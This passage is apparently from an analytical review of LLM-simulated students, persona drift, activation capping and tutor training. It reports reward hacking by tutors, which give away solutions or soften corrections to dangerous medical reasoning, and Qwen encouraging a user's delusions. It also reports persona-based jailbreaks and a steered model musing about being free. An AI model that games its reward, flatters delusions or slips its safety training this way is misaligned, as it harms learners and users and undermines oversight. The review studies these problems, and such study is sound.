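The researchers had good reason to expect one important direction. Before the subtraction, they had used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards, tricksters and ghosts to consultants, reviewers and analysts, with the ordinary assistant almost at the consultants' end.

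They placed each reply on the axis by averaging its activations and projecting the result onto the axis. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the assistant's average is (4, 5) and the roles' average is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the axis is (0.6, 0.8). A reply with average activations (2, 1) has the projection 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The assistant's projection is 6.4 and the roles' is 1.4, so this reply is much closer to role-play.

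### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues then had the three models, with no system prompt, talk to simulated users for up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated the experiment with three different models simulating the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but all three moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

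There was no opening instruction to fade, so fading can't explain this movement. The wording of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or practical steps kept the model at the assistant end. Emotional confessions, demands that the model reflect on itself and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away from that end.

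This matters to developers because models that had left the assistant end were more likely to do harm. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened it. The researchers' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum projection, τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations and v is the axis. If the projection h·v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ, and otherwise it leaves h unchanged. With τ = 5, the reply above is 3 short, so its activations become (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5.

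They tried this on Qwen and Llama, capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get round safety training, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

### Raphael drifts in the opposite direction

Lu and colleagues designed their cap to stop an assistant from turning into another character, but a simulated student usually fails by turning back into the assistant. The cap would hold Raphael at the assistant end of the axis, where he is not supposed to be, and might well make him better at subtraction than he should be.

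They saw this return in one conversation where they told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's projection fell at first, and questions about the broker's background lowered it further, but requests for explanations raised it until Qwen was back in the assistant's range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. This is a single example, but a maths lesson consists largely of requests for explanations and practical steps, so an ordinary lesson may move Raphael towards the assistant.

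The obvious adaptation is to set a maximum projection instead of a minimum. Lu and colleagues say this needs only a small change to the formula, but they don't report using it to keep a character in role. They did push models away from the assistant, with mixed results. When Qwen was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer. With a moderate push, it said it was born in São Paulo. With a stronger one, it began talking about what it would take to be free. The axis measures only distance from the assistant, so moving a model along it doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to a particular character, such as an eight-year-old.

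*Many Are My Names* (2026) found a similar opposition using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features. Strengthening certain features moved the model towards role-play, and suppressing them moved it back towards the assistant.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to what a simulated student needs. They had a model reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations. Because both reflections concerned the same conversation, most differences in topic should cancel out. Adding the resulting user direction to Qwen 3.5 9B made its requests shorter, plainer and more casual. Their score for resembling a real user's requests rose from 1.51 to 3.76 on a scale from 1 to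 5 at the best layer.

Pushing the model in the user direction while it simulated a student struggling with maths made its writing more like that of real students, but it exaggerated the student's behaviour, overshooting that of real users by an average of 17.9 percentage points. The push could also override the individual profile, so that an anxious pupil and a careless one would both become a generic user. In a separate test, the model's activity in the user direction weakened as conversations went on, which is good evidence that simulated users lose their role internally as well as in their wording.

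None of this makes the student know less. A short, grumpy message can still contain the right answer.

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) ties its correction to a particular character. At each turn, its training method pulls the model's internal state towards the character's correct response and away from the incorrect options. Someone therefore has to know what the character should say, which is easy when Raphael is doing subtraction and much harder when he is giving his opinion of school.

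### Taking after the partner

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied agents that negotiate with each other, such as a customer's agent booking a room from a hotel's agent. They counted cases of echoing, where an agent takes on its partner's role. The customer's agent might start offering the hotel's packages, for example. Luo and Laban also found echoing.

Depending on the model and subject, echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, typically after seven or more turns. More reasoning made no difference, with models averaging 32.7% at low reasoning effort and 32.9% at high. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer reduced echoing but didn't eliminate it. Targeted use of a structured response format cut it to 9%. Ordinary success measures wouldn't reveal echoing, because 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal.

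Models playing customers echoed their partners more often than models playing sellers. If copying were the only cause, both roles should echo about equally often. But a hotel agent is polite, informed and eager to help, much like the assistant these models are trained to be. A customer who starts talking like the agent may be copying its partner, returning to its training, or both. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly suggest that training data may favour business roles. The comparison between roles is uneven, though, because they tested 22 model configurations as the customer and only three as the seller, and one of those three was GPT-5, which had the lowest echoing rate among the reasoning models.

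The distinction matters for the remedy, though it may not matter much for how a simulated pupil turns out, since copying the teacher and returning to the assistant both lead to a pupil who can subtract. Luo and Laban's SELF and PARTNER labels removed echoing, but they would do less for a model that returns to its training without its partner's influence.

### Two models left talking

Changing the partner is the clearest way to separate its influence from the model's own habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting the proposal and the other opposing it. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired different models.

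When a model debated itself, its replies gradually drifted towards a style particular to that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku began commenting on the conversation, Grok stayed combative, and Nemotron became intensely agreeable. Ko and Geiping call these endpoints attractors, after the states that physical systems settle into. The same pattern appeared when they removed the opposing roles, and repeated runs ended in similar styles.

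One of their statistics is less convincing than it looks. They compare the distance between two models' final replies with the spread of one model's own replies, and treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both models, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with identical sets of replies would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The repeated runs and the differences in style are better evidence of separation.

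Ko and Geiping describe an extreme example of drift from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. In about 90% or more of conversations between two copies of the model, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols.

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. Some of this closeness is expected because two replies from the same debate share its examples, unlike replies from separate debates.

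Some models were also influenced more than others. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own endpoint towards its partner's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more than they did when debating themselves, so at least one recognisable habit passed from model to model.

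Models also differed in how well they kept their assigned opinions. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral views whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose the proposal became more supportive of it. Grok kept its strong position throughout. So both explanations are partly right. A model tends to drift towards a particular position by itself, and its conversation partner can change how it gets there. A simulated student tested with one AI tutor may therefore drift differently with another.

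### Reminding the model who it is

The easiest remedy is to repeat the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether the timing and content of these reminders matter. It builds on the earlier study of simulated students with ADHD and shares some of its researchers.

Again, a student with frequent or moderate symptoms told a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student. With six conditions, four models, two levels of symptoms and 25 runs of each combination, there were 1,200 conversations.

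After every four turns, all four models rated those turns for 18 symptoms without seeing the persona. Their average total, from 0 to 54, was the student's score at that checkpoint. There were seven checkpoints.

The researchers compared three kinds of message:

- The full persona, word for word.
- A two-sentence reminder to remember the persona and reflect it naturally.
- A specific instruction of two to four sentences. A monitoring model compared the latest ratings with those from the first checkpoint and wrote this for the situation, telling the student which symptoms to show more or less.

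On the fixed schedule, the message came after checkpoints two, four and six. On the adaptive schedule, it came after any checkpoint from two to six if the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its starting value. The specific instruction was used only on the adaptive schedule. Each message applied to the student's next reply and was then removed from the conversation.

| Message and timing | Typical number of messages | First score | Last score | Change per checkpoint, from the second on | Reduction in that decline |
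|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona, adaptive | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, adaptive | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

Every kind of message slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Sending messages only after signs of drift had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it usually led to more messages. By the time the score had moved far enough to trigger a message, the student had already drifted.

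Content mattered more, with the full persona beating the short reminder by 0.28 points per checkpoint, a small but statistically significant difference. For students with moderate symptoms, the short reminder had no significant effect, perhaps because the model drifts from "sometimes distracted" more easily than from "frequently distracted".

The 87% figure leaves out the early part of the conversation. No message could take effect until after the second checkpoint, and by then the students had already lost roughly 6 to 8 points. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with the specific instructions and 19.9 without any messages, so the instructions reduced the drop by about 61%. They mostly prevented further decline after the first drop, so a developer would probably do better to start sending them sooner.

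The specific instructions also had an unfair advantage. The monitor saw the same 18 symptoms that the judges used, along with the student's score on each, so it could coach the student on what the judges would score. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the condition combined several changes: a new message, recent context, detailed ratings and another model. No human rated the conversations, so the students might have become more symptomatic without becoming more believable.

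### How long a reminder lasts

The fixed schedule also shows how quickly reminders wear off. When a message came between two checkpoints, the score hardly moved, falling by 0.55 points with the short reminder and rising by 0.82 with the full persona. Without a message, it fell by about 5 points. Some of that difference comes from the steep early drop, which happened before any messages. Still, we would expect the effect to be short-lived, because each message was in the prompt for only one of the student's two replies before the next rating.

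Leins and colleagues then ran 400 more conversations with five fixed messages instead of three. The students' final scores were only slightly higher, at 12.2 compared with 10.9 for the short reminder and 13.6 compared with 13.2 for the full persona. The researchers didn't try leaving the messages in the conversation, which might have made the effect last longer.

These results fit the idea that an instruction loses influence as the conversation grows, since repeating it helps. But repeating the whole persona just before a reply only kept the score roughly steady and didn't return it to its starting level, so something else was probably keeping it lower. The model may have been returning to its usual assistant persona or matching the tone of the calm, attentive friend in the conversation. The conversation may also have moved to topics that gave the student fewer chances to show symptoms, as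 in the earlier ADHD study.

Someone building a simulated student could sensibly start by repeating the full persona on a fixed schedule, which works with closed models and, unlike reinforcement learning for consistency, needs no training. A specific correction may work better, and Raphael wouldn't need a second model to rate him, because a program that checks his answers could also restate his rule before his next reply. Pipelines that fix the knowledge state outside the model can go further by choosing his answer before the model writes anything. Reminders can slow the loss of a character's manner, but whether they slow the return of knowledge it shouldn't have equally well is still untested, because Leins and colleagues' simulated students had to show symptoms and weren't given misconceptions to maintain.

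## Whether a simulated student stands in for a real one

People who say that a simulated pupil is realistic may mean quite different things. Researchers use at least four standards:

- People find the simulated pupil believable.
- A simulated group gets the same average score as a real group.
- Simulated pupils get the same questions wrong as real ones.
- A simulated pupil gives the answers that one particular real pupil would give.

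An invented example shows how a simulator can meet one standard and fail the next. Ana subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Her classmate Dina adds ten when she needs to, but never borrows it from the next column. Three simulators, called Chatty, Careless and Muddled, each play both girls.

| Who answers | 186 − 125 | 58 − 24 | 182 − 125 | 63 − 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61 | 34 | 57 | 34 |
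| The real Ana | 61 | 34 | 63 | 46 |
| The real Dina | 61 | 34 | 67 | 44 |
| Chatty as Ana | 61 | 34 | 57 | 34 |
| Chatty as Dina | 61 | 34 | 57 | 34 |
| Careless as Ana | 51 | 33 | 57 | 34 |
| Careless as Dina | 62 | 24 | 57 | 34 |
| Muddled as Ana | 61 | 34 | 67 | 44 |
| Muddled as Dina | 61 | 34 | 63 | 46 |

Chatty sounds just like an eight-year-old but gets every problem right, while the real girls average 50%. Careless matches that average but misses the two problems that both girls can do. Muddled misses the same problems as the real girls, but it gives each girl the other's wrong answers. Those answers would be good enough to use as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, but a teacher who practised on Muddled's Ana would diagnose the wrong misconception.

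A simulator that predicted every answer from every pupil would also match the average and the pattern of errors. It could still fail to be believable, for instance if Ana explained her 63 the way a textbook would.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tutoring, calls surface plausibility the weakest form of validation, but it is a popular one. BEAGLE tested for it with animations of code being written, and *PEARL* (2026), a study of training AI tutors, did so by having experts guess whether replies came from real or simulated students. Matching an average isn't much harder, since random mistakes were enough to match the Norwegian pupils' average.

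### Guessing a real pupil's next line

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter test in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*. They took 1,911 online chats from Eedi in which a trained human tutor helped a middle-school pupil with a multiple-choice maths problem. At each of the pupil's turns, a model read the real conversation so far and wrote the next line. The researchers compared the model's line with what the pupil actually wrote on six aspects of behaviour.

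| Aspect | What they compared |
|---|---|
| Type of move | Whether both lines did the same thing, such as answering or asking for information |
| Correctness | Whether both were right or both wrong |
| Errors | When the real pupil was wrong, whether the simulated one made the same mistake |
| Learning | How much each line changed an estimate of the pupil's skills |
| Language | Similarity of meaning and overlap in wording, scored separately |
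| Effect on the tutor | How likely the simulated line made the tutor's real next reply |

They tried several prompts and also trained two small Llama models on 1,147 of the conversations. The test used 382 others. Here are the main results for four of the seven scores:

| Method | Same type of move | Same correctness | Same error | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% | 0.55 |
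| Personality profile, GPT-4.1 | 52.7% | 60.4% | 3.1% | 0.57 |
| Prompt with reasoning, GPT-5 mini | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, 3 billion parameters | 66.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8 billion parameters | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% | 0.74 |
| The same, with preference training | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% | 0.74 |
| Summary of the real conversation, GPT-4.1 | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% | 0.60 |

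Training on real conversations clearly worked better than prompting on every measure except correctness. Scarlatos and colleagues explain that prompted models and real pupils both gave mostly correct answers, so the two often matched even if the model could not predict what a particular pupil would do.

The results in the error column are the most discouraging. The best of the trained models made the pupil's actual mistake about one time in twelve. GPT-4.1 did so less than one time in five, even when given a summary of the whole conversation that described the pupil's behaviour in advance.

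Preference training rewarded the models for their average across all seven scores. It raised most scores slightly but lowered the score for errors. The researchers suspect that the models' sample replies contained the right mistake too rarely for the models to learn from it. They also warn that a model trained on scores from other models can learn to exploit mistakes in that scoring.

Three people with experience teaching or tutoring maths rated some of the replies and broadly agreed with the automatic scores. They found the same error in 6.1% of cases for a trained model, 4.1% for the plain prompt and 24.5% for the summary. Those percentages fit 3, 2 and 12 cases out of 49, so the ratings don't show a clear difference in errors between the trained model and the plain prompt.

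The trained models were better at playing a typical pupil than a particular one. Some real pupils wrote at length and others sounded helpless throughout, but the simulated pupils all behaved similarly. Their turns were also too short. The 8-billion-parameter model with preference training averaged 2.3 words a turn, compared with 4.1 for real pupils and 10.9 for GPT-4.1 with an example conversation in its prompt.

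No simulator could score 100% on this test, because a real pupil who had the same conversation twice wouldn't write the same lines. Without such repeats, nobody knows what the highest possible score is. The test is also easier than real use in one way, because the model always continues a real conversation rather than one containing its own earlier lines. This means persona drift can't show up.

### Adding the pupil's past

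A model that sees only the current conversation is unlikely to predict a particular pupil. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore added each pupil's history in *Who Am I?*, which shares several researchers with the last study. Their data covers 670 pupils, with 66,705 answers and 1,775 conversations with tutors.

One model turns the pupil's last eight answers and last three conversations into a profile of skills, misconceptions and habits of speech. A second model generates the pupil's next line from that profile. During training, the first model received a higher reward when its profile made the pupil's real lines more probable.

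The trained system matched the pupil's type of move 64.4% of the time and correctness 51.6% of the time. The same small model, fine-tuned without any history, scored 58.6% and 46.5%, so history helps modestly. GPT-5.4, prompted with the pupil's past work, reached at most 49.5% and 46.6%. Giving the simulator another pupil's history is a good check on any method like this. If its predictions barely get worse, it is still simulating a typical pupil.

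### Sixty learners

*StudentSim*, published in September 2026, trains a separate simulator for each of 60 learners. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, first learns the common mistakes in a subject from the pooled records of 100 chess players, 200 learners of English or 200 maths students. A copy of that model is then trained on one learner's own records and tested on that learner's later work.

| | Chess | English writing | Mathematics |
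|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Training records per learner | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |
| Behavioural fidelity | Picks the move the player made | Writes essays with a similar rate and mix of errors | Picks the learner's answer from up to four options |
| Guidance responsiveness | Picks a chess engine's best move after guidance | Writes the teacher's correction after guidance | Picks the correct answer after guidance |

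Both measures run from 0 to 1. Maia2, in the table below, is a program that predicts human chess moves from a player's rating and can't read guidance.

| Model | Chess: fidelity | Chess: responsiveness | English: fidelity | English: responsiveness | Maths: fidelity | Maths: responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | – | – | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | – | – | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
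| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

In one chess position, three players made three different moves. StudentSim, which is trained on individuals, predicted each move correctly. Maia2 predicted the same move for all three players, and GPT-5.4 got all three wrong.

The overall chess result, 0.51 for StudentSim and 0.23 for GPT-5.4, overstates the gap between them. StudentSim's prompt included five likely moves from Maia2, while GPT-5.4's did not. GPT-5.4 also had to reply with just a move and no reasoning. Maia2 is the fairer comparison, and StudentSim beat it by about 0.06.

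The maths result has a more serious problem, because the learner had answered correctly in 70.6% of the test records. An expert who ignored the learner and always picked the correct option would score about 0.71, higher than StudentSim's 0.64, without predicting a single mistake. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of whether a simulator can predict this learner's mistakes. For that, we would need the score on the other 29.4% of records alone.

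The English measure produces high scores for a different reason. It assigns full marks for any type of error that appears in neither essay, which probably helps an untrained model reach 0.51.

It is also unclear how much the individual stage adds. When the researchers replaced the pooled records with one player's own records repeated 100 times, fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.46 for the three players they tested, which is good evidence for pooling. They did not test the pooled stage without the individual one, which would have measured the value of individual training. In maths, the individual stage lasted only three training steps.

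### Learning from guidance that always works

A simulated student who corrects herself after any comment would score well on guidance responsiveness, and the training data encourages this behavior. No record shows what a real learner did after reading the guidance. Each one ends with the engine's best move, the teacher's correction or the answer key, so the guidance succeeds in every example.

The researchers defend this choice by arguing that training a tutor requires checking whether its guidance has the intended effect, and that collecting real learners' revisions would be very expensive. Both points are reasonable, but the measure then describes how well a model can follow a hint, and a learner may do much worse. In maths, StudentSim corrected 92% of its mistakes after one message. In the British classroom trial, real pupils corrected about 65% of theirs after a written hint, though the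 questions and pupils were different.

The chess results by type of guidance suggest the same worry. When the guidance explained the mistake and named the better move, StudentSim played the engine's choice 99.6% of the time. When the guidance only asked leading questions, it still did so 76.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for GPT-5.4. That is quite possibly better than some of the players it was imitating would have done.

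### A chess tutor and its reward

The researchers then used the simulator to train a tutor. The tutor sees a position and a player's bad move and writes guidance. The simulator reads the guidance and chooses a new move, and a chess engine measures how much better the new move is than the bad one. The tutor's reward is based on that improvement.

They compared this tutor with the same model before reinforcement learning, and with one trained the same way with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Eight competitive chess players rated the guidance without knowing which tutor wrote it, giving 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions.

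| Tutor | Responses without a seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance, 1–5 | Personalisation, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor also came first in all three columns when the researchers counted only the three strongest players. But its reward included two penalties that the GPT-5.4 version lacked, one for misdescribing the board and one for straying from a Socratic style, meaning teaching by asking questions. The raters scored accuracy, and they judged personalisation for a student who preferred Socratic teaching. Those two columns show the largest gains, and the penalties may account for most of them. The penalties don't explain the gain in guidance quality as easily, but that gain is small, from 3.08 to 3.31.

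*StudentSim* attributes all the gains to the trained simulator because both extra parts use the simulator's internal activity, and closed models such as GPT-5.4 don't expose theirs. A fairer test would attach similar parts to an open model that hadn't been trained on students' records, or give the GPT-5.4 tutor separate checks for accuracy and style.

The tutor also trained on the pooled simulator rather than an individual one, so the experiment can't show that imitating a particular learner makes a better tutor. It shows that a tutor trained on a small simulator with well-chosen checks can write explanations that good players prefer. Nobody tested whether those explanations improve anyone's chess.

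### Useful without being like a child

A simulated student can be useful without thinking like a real one. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) train maths tutors using an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no persona as the student. The model gets problems wrong because it can't solve them reliably, so it has no hidden expertise to reveal. The tutor has to find the student's mistakes and get the student to correct them.

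Before tutoring, they measure how often the student solves a problem similar to the one in the lesson. Afterwards the student tries that problem again, seeing its own lines from the lesson but not the tutor's. When the student has improved, the gain is:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the student succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 10 of 16 afterwards, the gain is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.5.

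An earlier method tested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, so the tutor could earn the reward most easily by stating the answer. Changing the test removed that advantage, but the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, with the same gain for the simulated student. Training didn't discourage this because giving away the solution didn't lower the reward. Macina and colleagues therefore added a penalty for handing over the solution or saying anything false.

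The tutors trained with simulated students improved on independent tests. On MathDial, an automatic scorer rated the largest tutor's replies above a human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. But the tutor also learned to stop setting independent work, because each training conversation covered only one problem and the benefit would have come after it ended. Real students need a teacher who gradually withdraws help. It is still unknown whether the tutors' other skills carry over to teaching people.

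### Tutors that exploit their students

A tutor in training learns whatever behavior raises its reward. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) trained a tutor for groups of simulated medical students. When the reward depended on the group reaching the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to announce the diagnosis early. When it depended on friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections to dangerous medical reasoning.

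Quirks of the simulated student can cause similar problems. If the student corrects herself after almost any comment, the tutor can succeed without explaining well. Adak and colleagues add that the model playing the student and the model judging the lesson may share biases. The tutor could then satisfy both models without teaching anything.

One precaution is to test the tutor on simulated students it didn't train with. *PEARL* did this with two other simulators, and the trained tutor scored 11.0 and 14.9 points higher than the baseline. This makes it less likely that the tutor had only adapted to one simulator's habits. It could still have adapted to habits that all the simulators share, and being too easy to teach is a very common one.

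### What real pupils would add

The four standards are not enough for training tutors, because a simulator could meet all of them by giving the right answers before a lesson, yet respond to the lesson itself in a completely unrealistic way. Adak and colleagues call the missing quality interventional fidelity, meaning that the simulated learner changes as a real one would in response to different tutor actions.

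Measuring how pupils respond to help requires giving real pupils different help for the same mistake. A learning platform could randomly give each pupil a relevant hint, an irrelevant hint or a simple request to try again, and record what the pupil does next. Those records would supply the real revisions that StudentSim's training data lacks.

Evidence about learning itself is scarce. Of the 88 studies of AI tutoring that Adak and colleagues examined, 10 measured whether people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies had different aims, so the fact that they didn't measure learning isn't necessarily a failing.

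The results from real learners are mixed in ways that a simulation could easily miss. In one study, a conversational tutor made people more engaged, but they didn't learn significantly more in the short term than people who only read the material. Long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, didn't by itself lead pupils to have substantial tutoring conversations. A simulated student always replies, so it can't reveal that problem. But in a five-month high school trial, pupils did better on an unassisted final exam when an AI system adapted the order of their practice problems than when the order was fixed.

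Scarlatos and colleagues recommend trials with real students before wide deployment of any tool developed on simulated ones. Such a trial could also test the simulator. Suppose simulated students gain 30 points with tutor A and 20 with tutor B. Real students are then randomly assigned to the tutors and tested weeks later on new problems. If they gain 12 points with A and 8 with B, the simulator overestimated the gains but ranked the tutors correctly. If they gain 8 with A and 12 with B, it ranked the tutors incorrectly, even if it had accurately predicted the students' answers before the lessons.
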